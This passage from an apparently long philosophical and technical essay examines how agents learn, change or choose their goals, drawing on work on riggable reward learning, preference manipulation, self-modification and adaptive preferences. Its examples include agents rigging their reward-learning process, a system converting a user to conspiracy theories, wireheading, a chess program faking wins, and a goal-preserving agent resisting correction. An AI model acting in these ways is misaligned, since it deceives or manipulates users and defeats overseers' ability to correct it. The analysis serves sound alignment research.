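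*MONA* (2025) restates a graphical test by Everitt and colleagues. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to its utility. Such a chain runs through the goal in the first graph but not in the second, so the agent can have an incentive to control the goal only in the first.

A goal-learning process assigns each goal R a probability P(R | h) after each complete history h. Armstrong and colleagues call it **uninfluenceable** if it fits the second graph, which means that for some fixed rule P(R | μ),

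P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here μ ranges over the environments the agent thinks possible. The history then affects the probability of a goal only through what it reveals about the environment. For the child, the environment is what each parent would say.

Somebody has to supply the rule P(R | μ), which connects facts to goals. For example, a child could know exactly what both parents think and still wonder whether their opinions should determine the child's goal.

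They call a process **unriggable** if the agent cannot change the *expected* result. Averaged over what it might observe, the final weighting of the goals must be the same whatever policy it follows, and this must hold at every stage. The child's process can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Property |
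|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals their shared answer. If they are certain to disagree, the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask, so asking doesn't count as learning.

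When all four combinations are equally likely, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks. But no fixed rule that assigns probabilities to the goals in each environment could produce the child's beliefs. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule would have to assign banking probability 1, because a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and also probability 0, because a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. Whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the goal, but the child can't tell in advance which goal each parent would name.

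### What an agent will give up to get an easier goal

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that people can't expect evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction. Someone who is 50% confident that a claim is true may be more or less confident after an investigation, but the average of their possible confidence levels afterward, weighted by probability, must be 50%.

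Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average goal after each history. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments, but the agent's predictions about what it will observe stay the same. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both processes.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the second process may involve very strange goals. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the construction gives the child an equal mixture of the two goals if the parents disagree. If both would say "banker", it gives the child 3/2 of the banker's reward function *minus* 1/2 of the doctor's, so the child would lose reward for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent suggested. The mixture and this goal average to the banker's goal alone when the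 mother says "banker", as they should.

An agent can also completely reverse an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal will be for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Whether or not it swaps, the goal has a probability of 1/2 of being a white win and 1/2 of being a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

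A riggable process can have a worse effect, leading the agent to choose an action that scores lower than another under every possible goal. Suppose that the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 whichever goal turns out to be right. Scored by the goal each parent would name, asking the mother gets the child 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gets 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking her scores lower than asking the father under both goals, with 9 instead of 10 by the banker's reward function and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

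Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its goals, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. If a riggable process seems to work well, the particular rewards involved may therefore be the reason.

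The child prefers the banker's goal because its expected reward is a larger number, but the size of that number depends partly on the unit. Multiplying the doctor's rewards by 100 would change nothing about medicine or the parents, yet the child would then ask the father. The trustees would make the same mistake if they agreed to adopt whatever goal a founder's child names and then chose which child to visit by expected score. If the daughter would say "longer lives" and the son "less pain", they would visit the daughter when they measure pain relief in years and the son when they measure it in months. A higher expected score is a reason to adopt a goal only if the trustees treat a high score as an aim in itself.

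In a sense, the child does that. It maximises Σ_R P(R | h) R(h), averaged over the histories its policy might produce. Like the trust's weighted average of two goals, this sum is itself a single reward function. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can't tell from this combined function whether the process that produced it was riggable. The child makes no mistake by the standard of the combined function, and its behaviour looks mistaken only to someone who thinks that asking a parent was supposed to reveal which career is right.

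### Needless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world of twelve squares to see these problems in practice. Money lies one step north of the starting square and is worth 10 if the goal is banking. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 if the goal is medicine. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent gives both goals equal weight until it first reaches a parent, then adopts the goal that parent names.

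For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother *would* say if asked. They treated her answer as correct and ran the training 1,000 times for each case. The scores for the best policies were:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
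| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent gets there in one step. The ordinary agent also knows what the mother would say, but its goal doesn't change until she says it, so it takes five steps to visit her and come back. The detour makes it worse off under both goals.

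In the second case, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both. Until it asks, it still gives banking half the weight, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the goal that both parents would have named, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1. An agent can therefore also influence its goal by refusing to ask. Similarly, a trustee who suspects that the deed is about pain might put off looking for it to keep funding screening.

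In the third case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects to score 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have said the opposite, and the agent then scores −0.3 when judged by her answer, so its true average is 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother and averages 5.0. When the parents always agree, the two agents behave identically.

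### Asking what the answer would have been

The method behind the counterfactual agent can make any goal-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it by imagining an agent that must maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't affect it, but if somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own first. The solution is to have the agent maximise the reward function that somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

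More formally, the designers choose a default policy π and let the environment determine the goal through what would happen under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

Since π is fixed, the agent's actual actions do not appear on the right-hand side. In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother.

The numbers in the table depend heavily on this choice. If the default had been to walk to the father, medicine would have been the right goal in the first case, and the agent that scored 9.9 would have spent its time on the wrong career. In the third case, the ordinary agent would have been right every time. The simulated world contains no reason to prefer the mother's answer. The agent can use a causal model to predict what each parent would say under each policy, but the designers have to decide which parent's answer should count.

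The agent also has to know what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, and such counterfactuals can be impossible to determine from data. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designers must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely. They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance.

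This is a serious drawback, because the main reason to let an agent keep learning its goal was so that people could correct it. If the child faints at the sight of blood on the way to medical school, the mother may sensibly change her mind. A child bound by what the mother would have said at the start will ignore her new advice unless the rule allowed for such discoveries. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

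An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still manipulate people for other reasons. If the trust's goal is fixed as getting patients to *report* less pain, the trustees cannot influence that goal, but they can achieve it by making patients afraid to complain.

### When the teacher changes

Both the repair and the assistance games assume that a person's answer under the default policy is the right one to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of what the agent does. For example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both instructions are sincere, and predicting exactly when she will change her mind wouldn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

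Carroll and colleagues show that two obvious policies can go badly wrong. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him gives a positive total whenever it expects more than two rounds, because one loss of 100 leads to repeated gains of 100. If it always uses his initial preferences, it will not try to convert him. But if Bob is already a believer when it starts, it will keep showing him the theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

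They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they would have the system do nothing in many settings.

Carroll and colleagues also find that changing the details of Bob's story can reverse people's judgement of it, even if every probability and reward stays the same. In some versions, the system's influence seems to do him good. We could imagine that Bob dreads exercise until the system gets him started. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal model alone.

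*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change people's preferences instead of deciding which preferences are right. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. It then caps both the change in any single step and the total over time. This allows people to change, and the system to learn from them, but prevents the system from causing large or rapid shifts. The limit depends on the baseline, just as the counterfactual repair depends on the default policy. *Constructive Alignment* holds that the appropriate baseline varies with culture and context, and suggests that in education it might be the influence of a human tutor. A tutor may change a pupil's goals a great deal, so this baseline is justified only to the extent that we have good reasons to trust tutors with that influence.

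## Whether expected utility can recommend a change of goal

An agent may also think about replacing its goal itself, and expected utility looks like a natural way to decide. Suppose the trustees now aim at longer lives and wonder whether to aim at less pain instead. If they keep their goal they will fund screening, and if they switch they will fund the clinic:

| | Keep "longer lives" | Switch to "less pain" |
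|---|---|---|
| Life-years added | 100 | 10 |
| Years of severe pain relieved | 20 | 90 |

The trustees should keep their goal if they score the two choices by life-years, but switch if they score them by pain relief. Scoring each choice by the goal they would then have gives 100 for keeping and 90 for switching, but that ranking would reverse if they counted pain relief in months. This is the same mistake as choosing which parent to ask by the size of the reward. The causal model supplies all four figures in the table, but the trustees still have to decide which utility function to compare the choices by.

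### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step it chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a second version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly.) They compare three kinds of agent:

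- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function, and predicts that it will go on following its present policy however it changes itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every step by its present utility function, but predicts what its changed self will actually do.

Let u_t be the utility function at the present step t, h_k the history up to step k, and γ the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. The three agents maximise

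```
hedonistic:  E[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}(h_k) ]   if the present policy continues
ignorant:    E[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]       if the present policy continues
realistic:   E[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]       under the policies the agent will really have
```

Suppose an agent would get a utility of 0.6 per step by keeping its present goal. It could switch to a goal that every outcome satisfies completely, which would yield 1 per step as measured by the new goal. The agent would then have no reason to make an effort, so its behaviour would yield only 0.1 per step as measured by the old goal. If the first step after the decision has a weight of 1 and each later step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the weights add up to 10. Keeping the old goal is therefore worth 6, while switching is worth 10 by the new goal and 1 by the old one.

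| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The ignorant agent wrongly predicts that it will carry on as before. The hedonistic and realistic agents can agree on every fact. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would replace its goal even if it correctly predicted its own later behaviour.

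They prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that gives everything a score of 1 is an optimal policy, because no other policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by the *original* utility function, at least in the situations that arise. It can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster.

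In one illustration, a chess program rewarded for winning discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function. A hedonistic program sets its utility to 1 permanently. A realistic program leaves its utility function unchanged, because changing it would make the program stop trying to win. The theorem does not rule out a program that keeps its utility function but alters the chessboard software to report wins.

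Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, and they say it is nearly a tautology that the realistic agent does well by that measure. Their result therefore doesn't show that rational agents ought to be loyal to their goals. They assume that the original function is a good one. If it isn't, the realistic agent will pursue a bad goal and resist anyone who tries to correct it.

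The hedonistic agent has a different problem. Neither goal supports its choice to switch. Under the old goal, switching scores 1 and not switching scores 6. Under the new goal, both score 10, because every outcome satisfies the new goal, including those in which the agent never adopts it. Switching looks better only if the agent compares the old goal's 6 with the new goal's 10, which are on different scales.

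### When a goal recommends its own replacement

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a common argument that a pure maximiser able to foresee the effect of changing its utility function would never choose to change it. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a trust can use its budget to add 100 life-years through screening or 10 through a pain clinic. A rich donor who can tell real commitment from pretence would multiply that budget by fifteen, but only if the trust aimed to reduce pain. If the clinic's results grew in proportion, it would add 150 life-years. Trustees who care only about longer lives should then come to care about reducing pain, because that change would add more life-years.

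Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's observations can depend on its ordinary actions but not on its changes to itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that an agent has no incentive to protect from updates, and also defines the opposite incentive, which is to tamper with the goal. An agent has this incentive if its best choice changes when the value of switching goals is capped at the value of keeping the current one. Here the cap lowers the value of switching from 150 to 100, and the trustees' preference for switching becomes a tie, so by this definition the donor has given them a reason to tamper.

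Someone may also care what goals they have. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a man called Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, who strikes the right balance, his preferences will drift towards hers. His present desires favour the change, so he can recommend it to himself without relying on how his future self would score it. Everitt and colleagues' utility functions cannot refer to the agent's own modifications, so they also exclude people like Giang.

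In both cases, expected utility recommends a new goal. But the trustees' reason to adopt it comes from their concern for longer lives, and Giang's comes from his wish to be less solemn, so the calculation gives an agent no reason to change a final goal apart from what the agent already wants.

This also affects whether an agent will let itself learn. Suppose the trustees aim at longer lives, but a rule obliges them to adopt whatever goal the missing deed names, and they think it equally likely to name either. By their current goal, finding the deed gives an even chance of 100 or 10 life-years, or 55 on average, while burning it gives 100, so they should burn it. If their goal all along was *to do what the deed requires*, finding it is worth 95. Without it, their best option is to fund general practice, which adds 70 life-years or relieves 60 years of pain, for an average of 65, so they should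 search. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about machines. If learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn, whereas an agent uncertain about a fixed goal has no such motive.

### The timing problem

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis includes the same claim.

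In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). If an agent drops a goal today, it will not achieve that goal tomorrow, but by then the goal will no longer be its own. The agent never neglects a goal while it has that goal, so it never violates means-rationality.

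A well-known view of instrumental reason seems to support them. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) explains the requirement as a choice between intending the necessary means and not intending the end. If running is the only way to get fit, someone who wants to get fit can satisfy the requirement by running or by giving up on fitness.

A critic on the forum LessWrong answers with a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and does not press it. On the second day she is not neglecting her goal, because she no longer has it, but the critic thinks she was wrong to decide on the first day not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and keeping the goal was necessary to get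 one.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure then happens only after the agent has stopped having the goal. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in refusing a necessary means while one has the goal. Whether the person achieves the goal doesn't settle whether they were irrational, because success and failure can both be due to luck.

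*An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes a more exact principle from John Broome, which refers to a single time *t*. Suppose that at *t* a person intends an end, believes that it will not come about without a certain means, and believes that the means will not come about unless they intend it at *t*. Rationality then requires them to intend the means at *t*. If Marian still intends the wall to be blue when she decides against the button, she meets all three conditions, so the critic is right about her. If she gives up the goal of a blue wall at that same moment, she no longer meets the first condition and breaks no rule. The principle therefore forbids her to neglect a goal she still holds, but it does not forbid her to drop the goal.

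That leaves some of the timing problem, but less than its title suggests. Southan accepts in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally useful, and claims only that instrumental rationality does not *require* it. The argument does not predict that agents will drop their goals, and they may have other reasons to keep them. For example, giving up a goal may make a person less happy, and someone who thinks murder is wrong may have moral reasons to refuse a drug that would make them indifferent to it.

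The parties also disagree about what it is to have a goal. One commenter distinguishes a realistic agent, which maximises the total of its *present* evaluations of all future states, from a hedonistic agent, which evaluates each state by the goal it has at that time. Several commenters think that having a goal includes evaluating the whole future by it. Southan requires less, defining a goal as an end that the agent intends to bring about.

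Decision theory seems closer to the commenters' view. A utility function ranks complete outcomes, including what happens after the agent has ceased to care or to exist. People who write wills, for example, want certain things to happen after they die, when they will no longer want anything. An agent that *chooses* to abandon its goal fails to maximise expected utility if another option scores higher by the utility function it has when it chooses. However, an agent whose utility function changes without its choosing violates no rule of decision theory, and the theory does not specify which function an agent should have when it has no choice to make. The timing argument therefore shows at most that an agent may drop its goal, and does not give it a reason to do so.

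### Learning to like what one can get

People often come to want less because they can get less. Aesop's fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was suspicious of desires that adjust to the available options through a process the person does not notice or control, and he contrasted them with desires that people deliberately cultivate. On the hedonistic way of scoring, the fox does well because he has replaced a desire he could not satisfy with one he can.

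Later philosophers have defended some adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify these by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. That seems right for a runner who loses the use of her legs, takes up chess and comes to love it. It is more troubling for a servant who has stopped wanting wages because nobody would pay him any. A causal model could represent both changes with the same arrows, from a lost option to a lost desire.

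Endorsement is a weaker test than it looks, because whatever changes a person's desires may also change what they endorse. Pettigrew reports a similar worry about nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one option. A nudge passes one test of legitimacy if the person approves of it afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

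One of Pettigrew's cases shows that later approval of a choice can be weak evidence that the choice was right. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there is no such risk. But if she has a child now, she will come to love that child and prefer having them to having any other. She can correctly predict that she will be glad she did not wait, but this is a terrible reason not to wait.

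People also cannot always find a choice that they will approve of afterwards. Cheragh has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards so that she would judge the novel a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing it.

### Giving future values a vote

Paul calls an experience personally transformative when it changes what a person values, and epistemically transformative when nobody can know what it is like without having it. Becoming a parent may be both. Would-be parents then can't tell what their new life would be like, and even if they could, they wouldn't know whether to judge it by their present values or by the ones they would acquire. Paul suggests that they can choose partly on the basis of whether they want to discover who they would become. They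 already have that desire, so their present values can give them a reason to change their values, as in Giang's case.

Pettigrew's own proposal gives every stage of a life some weight. Pettigrew suggests that people making such choices should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. For each possible state s and action a, the collective's utility is a weighted average,

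U(a, s) = Σ_i α_i U_i(a, s),

where U_i is the person's utility function at time i and the weights α_i add up to 1. The person then calculates expected utility in the usual way, using their *present* probabilities.

His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. A conservation job would suit her present values, and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. After police training she would value conformity more, and police work would suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. To illustrate, conservation might score 7 by her present values, which she would keep in that job, while police work might score 3 by her present values and 8 by the values she would acquire. Conservation wins by 7 to 3 if she uses only her present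 values, but police work wins by 8 to 7 if she scores each job by the values she would have in it. If she gives her future values weight w and her present values weight 1 − w, police work scores 3(1 − w) + 8w = 3 + 5w, which is more than 7 only when w is above 0.8.

One proposal is that Aneri should use her present utilities, as she uses her present probabilities, because they could already include any concern she has for her later values. Pettigrew accepts that this would be a good answer if a utility function only summarized a person's preferences. But he treats utilities as real states of mind that come before preferences, so he thinks we still have to ask which utilities should guide a choice.

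Pettigrew does not think beliefs raise the same problem. If Aneri expects to learn something tomorrow that will probably make her more confident of rain, she should already be more confident today. Future values would work the same way if each were an estimate of the one true value of things, but he devotes a chapter to rejecting that assumption as implausibly strong. Without that assumption, the prediction that police training will make Aneri value conformity gives her no evidence that conformity is valuable.

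The average also requires the utilities of different selves to be on one scale, which raises the same problem of exchange rates that made it hard to weigh life-years against pain relief. Pettigrew adds that the ranking can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

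The weights are harder to justify. Pettigrew finds few strict limits on them, but thinks some are more reasonable than others. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, he would give more weight to selves who are psychologically close to the present one, such as those who share its memories and values. He would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present self.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this on Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once retired he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours Fernando's present values, partly because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By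 the same reasoning, she should bind herself now to buy the portraits, which seems wrong, or at least not obviously right. Burri would give more weight to the morally better values, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this because it leaves the weights open.

That openness protects the theory from the counterexample, but it also means the theory can't tell Fernando how much his later wishes count, because the formula takes their weight as an input. With a perfect causal model of how people change as they age, he could predict exactly what he will want at seventy and still give those wishes any weight from 0 to 1.

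### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Another approach is to have the agent choose among goals by a standard that does not belong to any one of them. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes such a standard and uses it to explain how people choose what to pursue. Unlike an ordinary learning agent, which is given an objective, Gershman's agent sets its own. It chooses a goal state g, gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and learns to get there. It chooses g using a "subjective function", a score for goals that depends on the agent's own internal state.

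His example of such a function is expected prediction error. For each goal, the agent keeps an estimate V̂ of the discounted reward it can get from where it is. At each step the prediction error is the reward it receives, plus the discounted estimate at the next state, minus the estimate at the present one:

δ_t = R(s_t) + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

If the agent adds up the discounted errors it expects, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel and leave

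Σ_t γ^t E[δ_t] = V(s) − V̂(s),

where V is the reward it will really get on average. The agent therefore prefers goals at which it will do better than it now estimates. Imagine a climber with an estimate of 0.9 for an easy hill, where she really will get 0.9, and an estimate of 0 for a cliff that she really has no hope of climbing. Both have an expected error of 0. If her estimate for an unfamiliar route is 0.2 and she could get 0.7, that route scores 0.5 and she chooses it. Once she has learned it, her estimate rises to 0.7 and the attraction disappears.

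An agent whose estimates already reflected everything it knew could not expect to beat them, so its expected error would be 0 for every goal. Similarly, people cannot expect evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction. Gershman's formula holds the estimate fixed, or lets it change slowly, while the agent looks ahead. The theory therefore applies only to agents whose estimates lag behind what they could foresee, and people's estimates may well do so.

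The theory fits a wide range of behaviour. In a gambling experiment that Gershman cites, people's reports of their wellbeing from moment to moment closely followed their recent prediction errors. People often prefer a series of rising payments to one that pays more in total. They tend to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid testing. The theory predicts this avoidance for anyone whose estimate is too optimistic, because the news will probably be worse than they expect.

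Children's play is another example. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds entered a room where some pencils were attached to the wall within easy reach and others were so high that the children had to jump for them. Most of the children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while most of those invited to play a game to get a pencil jumped for a high one. Adults can be just as determined about goals nobody needs them to have. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman calls this conditional rationality, pursuing a goal efficiently however arbitrary the choice of goal was.

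Most of these findings have other possible explanations, and Gershman leaves it to future experiments to test whether the theory can quantitatively predict people's choices of goals. If it can, we would know why the climber picked her route, but we could still ask whether she should pick goals that way.

Gershman acknowledges that, within the formalism, any subjective function is as good as any other, so he relies on five informal criteria to choose among them. A good subjective function should lead the agent to cover many goals without going round in circles, and to move on quickly to new goals it can achieve. It should also reuse calculations the agent already performs, be hard to cheat by self-deception, and not depend on arbitrary choices about how to describe the agent's situation. These criteria are sensible for someone building a versatile learner, but an agent that wanted only to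 look after one sick child would have no reason to want broad coverage.

A hedonistic agent can deceive itself by adopting a goal that everything satisfies. Gershman argues that using expected prediction error prevents this, because an agent that finds everything rewarding soon comes to expect that reward, and the error falls to 0. In the earlier example, the easy goal would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0. Until the agent's estimate catches up, though, that goal would have a very large expected error and would attract the agent more than any other.

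A second version of the theory is more vulnerable to self-deception. Gershman allows for agents that also care about reward itself, and scores goals by V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. When the agent has nothing left to learn, this reduces to αV. With α at 0.2, the easy goal is worth 2 and the honest one 1.2, so the agent deceives itself after all. Gershman suggests that α may vary between people and may determine how prone each is to this kind of self-deception.

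Gershman also replies with an evolutionary argument that creatures that enjoyed being eaten would not have lasted long. This explains why they are so rare, but it counts against the creatures' way of choosing goals only for someone who already cares about survival.

The agent's freedom to choose its goals is also more limited than it seems. Gershman points out that one can rewrite any problem with two levels as an ordinary problem with one level and a longer description of each state. In that form, the agent has a single fixed objective, to be pleasantly surprised, and it changes its goals to achieve that. The climber may sincerely want each summit for its own sake while she is climbing, but she chooses it for the expected surprise. If she asked whether surprise was worth pursuing, she would need another standard to judge it by, and she could ask the same question about that standard.

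The trustees would find the method a strange way to choose their goal. Suppose they correctly expect screening to add 100 life-years, but expect the clinic to relieve 50 years of pain when it would really relieve 90. The method recommends the goal of reducing pain because the staff have underestimated how much the clinic would relieve, and it will stop recommending that goal as soon as they correct the forecast. It would recommend even an unrelated goal, such as winning a brass band competition, if they had underestimated their chances of achieving it by a larger margin.

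## Whether reasoning can settle what to pursue for its own sake

A trustee who laughs at the brass band presumably thinks there are better reasons for choosing a goal than having underestimated one's chances. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any good reasons for choosing a final goal, and about how much causal knowledge could contribute to those reasons. The health trust is a useful test case because its trustees already know what their three programmes do.

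### Two mistakes behind a desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He recognises two kinds of reasoning. One deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only to find out what sum will pay his debts. The other deals with causes and effects. We want to avoid whatever we expect to hurt us, and we extend that aversion to anything we discover causes it. Someone who dreads toothache and learns that sugar brings it on will become wary of sugar, but the discovery won't matter to someone who is indifferent to both.

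Causal knowledge can therefore direct an impulse but cannot create one. Hume infers that it cannot defeat an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. A passion is unreasonable in only two cases: when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, and when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable rather than the passion. In any other case, he thinks, a passion is not contrary to reason, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger.

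Suppose one trustee favours the pain clinic for the sake of some quarry workers with crushed backs. If the quarry closed long ago and there are no such workers, the trustee is concerned about people who don't exist. If the workers exist but the clinic's drugs don't help crushed backs, the clinic is the wrong means of helping them. The trust's table is accurate, so the trustees are making neither mistake, and on Hume's account reason can't tell them which goal to have.

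People may feel that they are reasoning when they reflect that agony matters more than length of life. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. But real reasoning about ends, if there is any, would presumably feel calm too, so the feeling is not evidence either way about whether people can reason about ends.

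Hume also argues that a passion can't conflict with truth, because it doesn't represent anything. He says his anger no more refers to another object than his height does. This is hard to believe, since people are angry at somebody about something. But his argument requires only that a passion not be a description that could be true or false. A wish for somebody's agony to end, for example, is about the agony but doesn't describe it. An opponent could say that the wish includes a belief that ending the agony would be good, though Lewis's proof makes the simplest version of that reply very hard to defend.

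The more doubtful step is the claim that there are only two kinds of reasoning. Anyone who thinks people can also reason about what is worth wanting will reject it, and this part of the *Treatise* does not rule out that third kind.

### What science can tell someone who has to choose

The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar line but gave causal knowledge a much larger role. His 1904 essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* explains how scientists can help a person who is considering an end. They can say which means could achieve it, how likely those means are to work, and what else they would cause, and so what the person would lose in other things they value. Scientists can also check whether the person's ends are consistent, which may reveal an ultimate standard that the person has never put into words. Whether to keep that standard is a matter of will and conscience.

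Suppose a trustee claims to care only about length of life. The staff could point out that this trustee voted last year to fund a hospice, which relieves pain but doesn't lengthen life. The trustee must then either abandon the principle or disown the vote, but either choice would be consistent. The staff could add that funding nothing would also favour some values over others, since on Weber's view inaction has consequences too.

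Weber's example in *Science as a Vocation* is medicine, which presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering as far as possible. These aims conflict when a terminally ill patient begs the doctor to let him die, and medical science does not address whether his life is still worth living. The trust's table has a column for each aim. A doctor on the board can use medical expertise to improve the figures in either column, but not to decide which column should come first.

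General practice also gains no scientific standing from lying between the other two programmes. The 1904 essay denies that a position halfway between rival parties is scientifically more correct than the extremes. The trustees may have a good reason to compromise, but the reason they got from averaging depended on an exchange rate they had to choose.

Weber goes further when he says that ultimate values are in irreconcilable conflict, so each person must decide which is God and which is the devil. He is surely right that no experiment could refute the Sermon on the Mount, but that doesn't mean no argument could count against it. Weber himself allows, in his essay on objectivity, that judging ultimate values may be a task for speculative thought.

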